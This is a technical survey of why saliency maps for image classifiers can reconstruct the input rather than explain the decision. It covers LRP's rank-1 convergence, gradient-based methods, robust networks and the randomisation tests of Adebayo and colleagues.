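Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.3 because the two columns overlap by 0.7. Both columns send at least 30% of their relevance to the first unit and at least 40% to the second, so 70% of the relevance is distributed the same way wherever it came from. Only the other 30% can differ between the classes.

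Theorem 1 of Sixt and colleagues generalises this. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be non-negative matrices that approach a limit. Unless the limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles to each other, the product A₁A₂A₃⋯ converges to a rank-1 matrix. All the columns of such a matrix are multiples of a single column c, so one can write it as cγᵀ, where γ lists the multiples. Multiplying it by any v gives

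(cγᵀ)v = (γ·v) c

The starting vector determines only the number γ·v. If that number is negative, the map changes sign.

Sixt and colleagues explain the proof with a shrinking cone. The columns of the first matrix, drawn as arrows, have no negative entries, so they all lie in the same quadrant and span a cone. The columns of the next product are positive mixtures of these arrows, so they lie inside the cone, and each further matrix narrows it. In the example, the angle between the two arrows falls from 33° after one layer to 10° after two and 0.3° after five. Matrices with negative entries can avoid this narrowing. The matrix with columns (0, 1) and (−1, 0) turns every arrow by 90°, so perpendicular arrows stay perpendicular after any number of layers.

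The theorem as stated is slightly too broad. A matrix with columns (1, 0) and (1, 2) meets its conditions, but repeatedly multiplying the matrix by itself leaves the first column at (1, 0) while the second turns towards 45°. The last lines of the proof rule out columns like (1, 0), but the theorem doesn't state this condition. The gap does not affect the z⁺-rule, because the columns of its matrices each add up to 1, and the overlap argument then works whenever every pair of columns overlaps.

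The exception for columns at right angles matters more in practice. Two columns are at right angles if the two units have no positive contributor in common, as with units far apart in a convolutional layer. With 1 × 1 filters, relevance stays at its location, so convergence happens separately at each one. With overlapping 3 × 3 filters, convergence spreads across the image, but more slowly than in fully connected layers. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 have a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so a few successive 3 × 3 filters connect nearly all of them.

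The theorem assumes infinitely many layers, but real networks have finitely many. To see how fast the columns converge, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the channel sizes of VGG-16. For non-negative matrices, the differences between columns shrank exponentially and were within the computer's rounding error after seven multiplications.

### Measurements on trained networks

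Sixt and colleagues introduced a metric called cosine similarity convergence to measure convergence in real networks. They replace the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers and run the backward pass from there. Then they repeat this with different random numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the two results at each layer below. A value of 1 means the starting point no longer affects the direction of the result.

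They used five random vectors for each of 200 ImageNet images. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the methods that modify the backward pass reached at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input. Even in a network with only four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the median for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999.

For convolutional layers, however, the metric compares the two results separately at each location. A value near 1 shows that the mix of channels at a location is fixed, but the amount of relevance there could still depend on the class. Comparing the finished maps for the true class and a random class tests for this. These maps had a structural similarity close to 1 for the converging methods, against 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. Blank areas can inflate structural similarity, but they can't explain how little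 the z⁺-rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed on one image. After both maps were scaled to between 0 and 1, their absolute differences over the whole image added up to 0.000371.

Passing back some negative relevance does not always prevent convergence. LRP's αβ-rules weight positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier. PatternAttribution, which multiplies each weight by an estimate of the signal the unit detects, also converged. Theorem 1 does not cover PatternAttribution, and Sixt and colleagues offer only a partly empirical explanation, based on a single set of patterns.

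They also suggest why few people had noticed the problem. Most test images contain a single object, so a map that outlines the object looks right whatever class it is for. When a map looks wrong, people can easily blame the network rather than the attribution method. The fault may do little harm for some purposes. For example, they think local low-level features may be enough in brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, since the disease affects the whole brain and there is little conflicting evidence.

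### Why DeepLIFT escapes and other repairs help only in part

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the image, and passes the differences back. It keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance, but relevance can move from one total to the other because it changes sign when it goes through a negative weight.

Sixt and colleagues tested whether this exchange kept DeepLIFT from converging. They removed it, so that positive and negative relevance moved down the network separately, and the altered method converged about as fast as the z⁺-rule. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because the two versions differ only in the exchange.

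LRP's developers have recommended mixing rules, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and an αβ-rule in the convolutional ones. This makes the map depend on the class, but on VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the fully connected layers could only strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map, without changing the detail within each area. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) gives the example of a network whose last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, where the class can only rescale a fixed map on an 8 × 8 grid. The coarse pattern may depend on the class, but the fine lines do not, as in a Guided Grad-CAM map. On ResNet-50, the mixed rules did not prevent convergence across the image either.

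Another repair is to subtract one map from another. Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed contrastive LRP in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), after finding that LRP's maps did not discriminate between classes. Their method computes one map for the chosen class and one for all the other classes together, divides each by its sum, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive values. In the two-class example, after five layers this leaves (0.00243, 0) for A and (0, 0.00243) for B. Rescaling for display turns these into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which look completely different even though the difference comes from a quarter of one percent of the relevance. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the subtraction does not remove the underlying convergence. Gu, Yang and Tresp report that their maps for similar classes remain similar.

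Contrastive Excitation Backprop makes a similar subtraction, but only in the final layer. This adds negative entries to one matrix in the chain and makes the maps more class-sensitive. According to Sixt and colleagues, this added sensitivity would disappear in a network with more fully connected layers below the final one.

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, make the classes compete for each pixel. A pixel keeps its positive score for the chosen class only if no other class gives it a higher one, and its negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. Otherwise its score becomes zero. They apply this to gradient times input and to LRP. Competition cannot repair maps that have fully converged under the z⁺-rule, because the classes' maps would differ only by a factor equal to each class's logit, and the class with the highest logit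 would keep its score at every pixel.

### The reply from LRP's developers

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) responded to Sixt and colleagues in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Samek is one of LRP's inventors. They tested attribution methods on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, so they knew which object each question was about. On simple questions, LRP put an average of 85% of its relevance on that object, more than any other method they tried. The best version of LRP used the z⁺-rule in every hidden layer. They could not confirm that convergence had harmed the maps in their 12-layer network, and suggested that it might matter mainly in very deep networks.

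Sixt and Landgraf then trained a network of the same design, which answered 93.47% of questions correctly, and compared 1,000 maps. The map did not visibly change when they computed it for a wrong answer instead of the right one, but it highlighted other objects when they asked a different question about the same scene.

Both results have the same cause. The network combines the question with the image features partway up, so a new question changes the activations in the layers above, and the z⁺-rule uses those activations to divide the relevance. The choice of answer enters only at the top, where convergence removes its influence. LRP can therefore find the right object and still give no information about why the network answered "cube" and not "sphere". The high score of Arras and colleagues remains valid as a measure of how well LRP finds the object a question is about. The result in the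 six-layer network is also evidence that the problem is not limited to very deep networks.

Arras and colleagues also argue that similar maps for different classes are unsurprising in ordinary image classifiers, because the network processes the image in the same way for every class up to the last layer. Shared processing is a good reason to expect some overlap, but it doesn't explain near-identical maps. DeepLIFT sends relevance back through the same shared layers, and it converged only after Sixt and colleagues removed the exchange between positive and negative relevance. If the maps should be identical, they also can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

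*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), whose authors also include developers of LRP, criticises tests that scramble a network's upper layers. This criticism does not apply to comparisons between classes in an unchanged network.

The developers have also defended the z⁺-rule by deriving it from deep Taylor decomposition. This theory explains a unit's relevance by comparing the layer's input with a "root point", ideally one where the relevance is zero. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and the comparison is only reliable if both points lie in the same region. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points do not vary with the layer's input within a region, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If they do vary, they can be chosen to justify any map.

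They also checked where the usual rules place root points, using a three-layer network with random weights and 1,000 random inputs. Every rule they tested placed some root points outside the correct region. The theory therefore gives little reason to prefer the z⁺-rule to rules that keep negative relevance.

### Alignment with the input

Zheng and colleagues give a different explanation of why these maps change so little. They place guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule in a single class, which they call negative filtering rules. An ordinary backward step multiplies the signal r by the layer's weights W and by the on-off pattern M of its ReLUs. A filtering rule F sets some of the terms to zero. It is a negative filtering rule if, whenever it changes anything, it increases the dot product of the resulting signal with the activations A of the layer below:

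A · F(WM)r > A · WMr

With activations (2, 1), weights (2, −1) and an incoming signal of 3, the ordinary step gives (6, −3), whose dot product with the activations is 9. Dropping the negative weight gives (6, 0) and a dot product of 12. The cosine similarity with the activations rises from 0.6 to 0.89. On this view, each layer's signal comes to resemble that layer's activations, until at the input it resembles the image.

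This description is only approximate for the z⁺-rule, which also multiplies each unit's signal by a normalising factor that varies between units. The factor is 3/4 for the hidden unit above, which has a net input of 3 and positive contributions of 4, and 1 for a unit with no negative contributions. Zheng and colleagues disregard the factor because software rescales the finished map, but rescaling the whole map cannot undo differences between units. These differences probably don't change the general tendency.

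Zheng and colleagues argue that their account predicts the maps' behaviour better than rank-1 convergence does. They read the theory of Sixt and colleagues as implying that no change to the top layers can affect the map. To test this, they deleted most of the weights instead of randomising them. They kept 0.25% of the input units in a fully connected layer, about ten of 4,096, and only the first row and column of each filter in convolutional layers. The maps lost much of their content, whereas random weights had left them largely intact.

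The experiment shows that the maps can respond to changes in the upper layers. It is weaker evidence against Theorem 1, because the theorem has exceptions for columns of zeros and columns that do not overlap, and deleting nearly all the connections makes both far more common. The experiment also changes the network rather than the class, so it does not show whether a map for "cat" would differ from a map for "dog".

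Zheng and colleagues read the map as the information that the model used. How far one can accept this reading depends on whether the map changes with the class being explained. The leaves behind the bird may well be missing because the upper layers did not respond to leaves. But if the maps for two classes are the same, the map for the winning class shows only which features got through the layers that all classes share, and those features were available for any answer. This is useful to know, but it does not explain why the network chose one class over the other.

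An experiment by Zheng and colleagues supports this narrower reading. They ran the backward pass from a chosen layer of VGG-16, once from the strongest 10% of its active units and once from the weakest 10%. For layers near the image, the two maps differed in how closely they matched the input. For higher layers the difference vanished, and both maps approached the original one. Zheng and colleagues argue from this that the maps' stability does not come from large activations. Because the two groups share no units, the result also suggests that near the top of the network it hardly matters which units the backward pass starts from. Rank-1 convergence predicts the same for the z⁺-rule.

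Their best evidence for a link to the decision comes from networks with a backdoor, a pattern planted during training that makes the network give a label the attacker chose. Four types of backdoor each worked more than 99% of the time, and guided backpropagation maps highlighted the planted patterns, which did determine the label. However, a method that reconstructs the image would also show a conspicuous patch, whether or not the network responded to it. A fairer test would compare these maps with maps of the same images from a network without a backdoor.

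## How input structure enters methods that use the true gradient

Guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule lose information about the network's decision because they discard negative signals. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients keep those signals, so neither proof applies to them. Their maps can still look like the input. This resemblance sometimes comes from the method and sometimes accurately reflects the network.

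### Multiplying by the input

For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the gradient is the same list of weights everywhere, so averaging it along a path changes nothing. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore gives pixel i the score wᵢxᵢ, which is also what gradient times input gives. (The stray half in the formula of Adebayo and colleagues comes from an extra α inside the integral.)

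Take a bright pixel with the value 0.9, a dark one with the value 0.1, and two models with random weights:

| Model | Weights (bright, dark) | Scores (bright, dark) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −1.2 | 0.45, −0.12 |
| B | −0.8, 0.6 | −0.72, 0.06 |

Every sign changes between the two models, and model A gives the dark pixel the larger weight, but the bright pixel gets the larger absolute score in both. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and equal spread, the bright pixel gets the larger absolute score in 93% of models, or in 70% if it is only twice as bright as the dark one. A pixel with the value zero scores zero in every model, so the effect is strongest for images such as handwritten digits on a black background.

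As the example of the two investments showed, the product measures contribution, while the gradient measures sensitivity. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, prove a result that supports this reading of the product. For any logit S of a ReLU network with biases bₖ,

S = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂S/∂bₖ

The products therefore sum to the logit minus what the biases contribute. For example, if the hidden unit of the earlier small network has a bias of 1, then S = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1). At (2, 1), x₁ contributes 12, x₂ contributes −3 and the bias contributes 3, which gives a logit of 12.

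But the image's encoding determines which pixels have the value zero and so contribute nothing. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0, keeping the same weights and adjusting the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. The two networks gave the same output for every digit, with 98.3% accuracy.

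For a white stroke on a black background, the stroke and background pixels are 1 and 0 in the first encoding, and 0 and −1 in the second. Suppose that in both networks the gradient is 0.5 at a stroke pixel and −0.2 at a background pixel. Gradient times input then gives 0.5 and 0 in the first network, but 0 and 0.2 in the second. The map highlights the digit in the first network and the background in the second, although both networks compute the same thing.

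In the experiment, the plain gradient gave the same map for both networks, as did integrated gradients with a black baseline (the lowest pixel value in the data). Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps. Kindermans and colleagues then made integrated gradients fail with the black baseline too, using a shift that varied from pixel to pixel. To make the gradient times input map for a particular digit x show a cat ŝ, they calculated the shift by dividing ŝ by the gradient at each pixel and subtracting x. They limited the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline.

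This result is less damaging than it looks, because integrated gradients returns the same scores as before if the baseline shifts along with the data. Kindermans and colleagues themselves say that suitable normalisation of the data would have let many of the methods pass. Their test still shows that the scores depend on a reference point that the network does not supply. Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because guided backpropagation passes it. Guided backpropagation passes because it uses only the weights and the on-off pattern of the units, which the shift does not change.

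### Edges from an untrained filter

The plain gradient does not multiply by the input, but it can still show edges in a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

S = Σ ReLU(response at position (i, j))

Let a(i, j) be 1 if the unit at that position is on and 0 if it is off. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

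∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σ a(i − k, j − l) · w(k, l)

where k and l each run over −1, 0 and 1. The pixel's own value does not appear. Only the on-off pattern of the nine units around it matters. In an area of even brightness these units are all on or all off, so the gradient is constant. At an edge some may be on and others off, and the gradient takes a different value.

A one-dimensional version is easy to check by hand. The input is the row (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5), the filter is two pixels wide, and the table leaves out the pixels at the ends:

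| Filter | Gradient at the four middle pixels |
|---|---|
| (−0.7, 0.4) | 0, −0.7, 0.4, 0 |
| (0.9, −0.3) | 0.6, −0.3, 0.9, 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The first two filters mark the step between the third and fourth pixels of the row, but the third filter does not, because its units are on everywhere. Adebayo and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write as if every edge had its own activation pattern.

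These gradients are correct. With the first filter, the whole output comes from the single unit that straddles the step, so the untrained network does respond to the edge. The map is faithful, but it contains no information about training. In an earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues conjectured that a network's architecture largely determines the features in its lower layers, and that these features dominate the maps.

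The derivation is compatible with the theorem of Nie and colleagues that the gradient of a wide random network is noise, because the two use different top layers. The derivation adds up the responses, which gives every position a weight of +1, whereas Nie and colleagues gave each position its own random weight. If the top weights in the second row of the table alternate between +1 and −1, the gradient becomes (−1.2, 0.3, −0.9, 1.2), and the step no longer stands out from the flat areas. Many real classifiers average over positions near the top, but they also mix many filters with different signs. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may "perhaps" apply to deeper networks.

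### Logits that all move together

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, even if that amount varies with the image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that one can therefore change the gradient of a logit at will without changing the classifier's probabilities.

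Suppose the logits for classes A and B are 2x₁ and x₁, so the choice between them depends only on x₁. Adding g = 100x₂ to both logits changes the gradient of A's logit from (2, 0) to (2, 100). The second input now looks fifty times as important as the first, although it has no effect on either class's probability.

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves a softmax classifier's outputs unchanged, but it can make the logit gradients reconstruct the input. If g is c/2 times the sum of the squared pixel values, its gradient is c times the image. With a large c, the gradient of every logit is nearly a scaled copy of the image.

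Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, took a trained VGG-19, summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, and added ten times this sum to every logit. After this change, the Grad-CAM heatmaps for the soccer ball and maze logits both highlighted the top-left corner of the image. The heatmaps for the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the addition, because the loss does not depend on it.

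Engineers don't normally add such terms, but ordinary training does little to prevent them either. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why the logit gradients of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure. Their answer treats the classifier as a hidden model of what images look like:

p(x, y = i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

Here fᵢ is the logit of class i, and Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Computing the class probabilities from this formula gives the usual softmax. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of fᵢ is also the gradient of log p(x | y = i). It points towards images that are more likely under the hidden model of class i, whether or not the change helps distinguish class i from other classes. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that logit gradients look meaningful when this hidden model resembles the real distribution of images.

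To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, a penalty that moves the hidden model closer to the data. Another used a penalty that moves it further away, and a third penalised large gradients. They then changed random inputs step by step to raise a chosen logit, and used a separately trained classifier to identify the results.

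| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images identified as the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Pushed away from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The gradient maps followed the same broad pattern. They were clearest for score matching and the gradient penalty, and noisiest for the network pushed away from the data. This supports the proposal, although the gradient penalty did best without explicit training on what images look like. The case for ordinary networks is weaker. The hidden model in the ordinary ResNet gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should produce a good hidden model.

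Srinivas and Fleuret also ran an ablation test, in which they replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy fell. In one version, they used the gradients of each of the four networks to choose which pixels to replace in images given to the ordinary network. Its accuracy fell less when they used gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than when they used its own. They treat this as evidence that those gradients are better. It may also mean that a method can do well on the test by using general knowledge of photographs, since another network's gradients contain no direct information about the weights of the network under test. They did not compare the gradients with an edge detector, which would have helped to settle this.

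One can avoid the problem of the shared term by explaining a different output. Subtracting one logit from another cancels g. Etmann and colleagues make the same point from the side of the decision: only the differences between scores determine which class wins. They subtract the logit of the nearest competing class. The gradient of a probability is a weighted sum of such differences:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · Σₖ pₖ · (∂f_c/∂x − ∂fₖ/∂x)

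*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that Grad-CAM heatmaps follow the same formula before their final ReLU. If two classes respond to the same area, subtracting one heatmap from the other removes what they share.

| Output explained | Does a shared term g change its gradient? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One logit | Yes | The map may show something that affects no probability |
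| Difference of two logits | No | Someone has to choose the comparison class |
| Probability | No | The gradient nearly vanishes when the probability is close to 0 or 1 |
| Logarithm of the probability | No | The gradient nearly vanishes when the probability is close to 1 |

With two classes and a probability of 0.99 for A, the gradient of that probability is only about 1% of the gradient of the logit difference. Rescaling the gradient for display hides how small it is but also magnifies any numerical noise. A companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023), generally recommends using probabilities, but for this reason makes an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM.

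*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse. Grad-CAM-type methods did better on probabilities, and integrated-gradients-type methods did better on logits. Such results can guide the choice between logits and probabilities for a particular method and task, but they do not remove the ambiguity in a single logit. A logit map may locate an object well and still include features that support every class equally.

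Ablation has the same weakness if it records the change in a logit, because g can change when a pixel is removed. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the probability or the accuracy instead. They also show that no choice of output makes a gradient at a single point fully reliable. For example, a ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the gradient by 10.

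### Networks trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training protects a network against changes like the one that made a network label the panda a busby. At each training step, an algorithm looks for the small change to the image that raises the loss most, and the network then learns from the altered image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the gradient of the loss looked like noise in ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible features in adversarially trained ones. They processed the gradients only by clipping and rescaling the values for display.

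*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found similar behaviour in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the image. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) found that networks trained directly to have such gradients became more robust.

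A true gradient that looks like the object in the image could be another case of input reconstruction. In a two-class linear classifier with no bias, robustness requires the gradient to resemble the input to some degree. Etmann and colleagues note that the distance from an image x to the decision boundary is |x · w| / ‖w‖, which is the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the weights w. For x = (3, 4), the distance is 3 with weights of (1, 0) and 5, the largest possible, with weights of (3, 4). The gradient of this classifier is w, so the classification of x is most robust when the gradient is a multiple of x.

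Deep networks follow this rule only loosely. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet with increasing penalties on the gradient of the loss. The typical similarity between gradient and image rose with the typical robustness of the network. But within any one network, they saw no relation between how robustly an image was classified and how closely its gradient matched it.

Better evidence comes from images with a conspicuous part that the network ignores. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built each image by stacking two square blocks in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class. The other contained a square patch with two diagonals, which was the same for both classes. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the patch changed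 almost none of their predictions.

An edge detector or a method that redraws the input would mark both blocks. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks marked the digit and suppressed the patch. Their resemblance to the object therefore comes from the network's weights rather than from a flaw in the method, since the calculation is the same for both kinds of network and only the weights differ.

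The ordinary networks' gradients marked both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected this was because the digit could have been in either place. When they always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients marked only the digit. They call the effect feature leakage and prove a version of it for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their theorem, the gradient of a classifier with the largest possible margin is equally large at every position where the informative feature can occur, and zero elsewhere.

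They also trained such networks on lists of ten numbers. In each list, one of the first five numbers was informative. The ordinary network's gradient was equally large for all five. After adversarial training, the gradient was large only for the informative number.

The leaked gradient is still a correct derivative. It probably reflects how the network would respond if the beginnings of a digit appeared where the patch is. It is a mistake to read it as showing what determined the present answer. The failure therefore differs from that of guided backpropagation, but both make an irrelevant part of the image look important.

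In a test on photographs, Shah and colleagues kept only a fraction of each image's pixels, blanked out the rest and trained new networks on the result. When they kept less than 40% of the pixels, those with the largest gradients in an ordinary ResNet were less useful for classification than those with the smallest, both on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. This test measures how informative the pixels are to a new network, so it is less direct than the experiment with the blocks.

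Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain how input structure can enter the gradient. Realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all pixel arrays. A small step along the surface gives another realistic image, while a step away from it adds what looks like noise. They prove that, for very small random changes, the share of the gradient that points off the surface equals the share of the output's response that comes from off-surface changes, with both shares computed from squared values. So if a network ignores off-surface noise, its gradient must look like a realistic change to the image.

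Robust training tends to produce such networks because a penalty on the gradient applies in every direction, but the network needs a response along the surface to classify images. It can lose its off-surface response without becoming less accurate. Srinivas and colleagues support this explanation with experiments but do not prove it for deep networks. On CIFAR-10, gradients became more realistic as they strengthened the robust training, then less realistic when the training was strong enough to reduce accuracy.

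They measured realism by comparing each gradient with one from a diffusion model, a network that generates images. The diffusion model had no access to the classifier, so a high score means that the gradient resembles the data, but not necessarily that it explains the decision. They also proved that an ideal classifier's gradient covers only the parts of an image that are informative about the class. If the background is informative too, an accurate map may cover the whole image.

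Work from 2026 supports the basic observation but limits what one can infer from it. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examined gradients used to reconstruct faces from trained classifiers. With adversarially trained classifiers, the gradients traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face for both of the people shown. Everyone has these features, so a recognisable face in the gradient does not explain why the network chose one person over another. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the inputs that a network assigns to a class. Even for the most robust networks, the match was only slightly better than chance. This suggests that robust networks process images less like people do than their gradient maps make it seem. The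 result is consistent with the clear gradients, which describe small changes around a real photograph.

Tsipras and colleagues found more direct evidence that robust gradients depend on the class. They followed the gradient of the loss far from the original image, allowing changes up to 50 times as large as those used in training on ImageNet. The results often looked like members of another class when the network was robust, while those from ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the original.

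A robust network's map still cannot be used to explain an ordinary network, because the two may rely on different features. In a simplified problem, Tsipras and colleagues show that an ordinary classifier can exceed 99% accuracy by combining many weak features, each of which an attacker can easily reverse. The robust classifier relies on a single strong feature that predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. A clear map of that feature would accurately describe the robust classifier but not the ordinary one.

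## Experiments that scramble the model or its training labels

A proof about random or very deep networks does not show how a method behaves on a particular trained network. A randomisation test checks this by making a saliency map from the trained network, destroying some of what the network has learned, making a second map for the same image, and comparing the two. Adebayo and colleagues made this a standard check for saliency maps. They either replaced weights with random numbers or trained a network on shuffled labels.

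### Random weights

Their largest experiment used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose five best guesses include the right label 93.9% of the time. They scrambled it in 17 steps, starting with the layer that computes the logits and working down towards the image. At each step they replaced one more block's weights, biases and other trained values with random numbers and remade the maps. They call this cascading randomisation. In a variant, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the others trained, to see which layers a map depends on. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

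The maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed as more of the network was scrambled, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The paper reports that their maps did not change on any network, however much of it was random. In one example, an Inception v4 network had been trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with entirely random weights.

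Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks were randomized, because multiplying by the input preserves it. SSIM, HOG similarity and the rank correlation of absolute scores all reflected the resemblance to the original maps. But the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

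Not all the measurements support the list of passes and fails. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so by this measure a method that passed looked as insensitive as two that failed. Grad-CAM's scores may have been inflated because its maps are smooth and its final ReLU can leave large areas blank. It therefore passes only on the basis of the other measures and how its maps looked.

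The claim that guided backpropagation maps never change also needs correcting. They change little while the scrambling is confined to the upper layers, where the network chooses a class, but they do change when it reaches the early layers. Sixt and colleagues obtained different maps when they repeated the test. They report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for the early layers. Nie and colleagues had also found that the map became blurry when they randomised the first layer of VGG-16.

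### Shuffled labels

For the other test, which they ran only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained networks on these images until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. The networks could only do this by memorising, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared the attribution maps from these networks with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

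| Method | Cascade of random weights | Shuffled labels | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected | Pass |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Picture persists, signs change | Picture persists, signs change | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | No change reported (but see the bug) | Map changes but still covers the digit | Fail |

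Shuffling the labels has an advantage over randomizing the weights, because the network still learns a definite function, though a useless one, that an attribution method should be able to describe. Guided backpropagation's maps changed when the labels were shuffled, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a viewer could easily accept such a map as an explanation.

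But some similarity between the maps is expected on this task, because the images are white strokes on a black background and differ only in their strokes. A network that has memorised random labels must use the strokes just as much as one that has learned to read digits. Faithful maps would therefore highlight the strokes for both networks, although they should differ in which strokes count for or against a label.

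Yona and Greenfeld made a related objection in 2021. According to Binder and colleagues' summary, they argued that some methods appear to fail because of the chosen task, not because they ignore the model. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found in the same year that the same method can perform very differently on the test when the model and the task change. These findings weaken any general ranking of methods based on digits. They do less to explain the result on Inception v3, since photographs have backgrounds that a scrambled network might well respond to. A clearer test would use an image with two separate objects and two networks, each trained to classify a different one. A faithful map would have to move from one object to the other when the network changes.

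### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector uses neither a model nor training data, so it is a natural baseline. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with saliency maps from Inception v3, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the closest maps, as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), and these methods also responded least to randomisation.

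They also blanked out everything in an image except its edges and recomputed the saliency maps. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the originals. They take this as a sign that saliency methods mostly use the edges of the image.

Neither comparison alone is enough to show input reconstruction, since a network may rely on edges. The methods with the most edge-like maps were also the least affected by scrambling, which is stronger evidence. If the edges in a map came from what the network had learned, destroying that learning should have changed them.

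The comparison also shows why these maps easily mislead people. The edges in a photograph of a bird include the outlines of its beak and eye, which a viewer would expect a bird classifier to use. An edge detector marks these outlines too, so finding them in a map is no evidence that the classifier used them.

### Whether signs count

In a short note from 2018, Sundararajan and Taly objected that the test had dropped the signs of the scores. Binder and colleagues report that keeping the signs changes the result for integrated gradients on the cascade from a fail to a pass. The results of Adebayo and colleagues agree. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations for integrated gradients, gradient times input and the plain gradient coincide, so if the gradient passes on this measure, the other two do as well.

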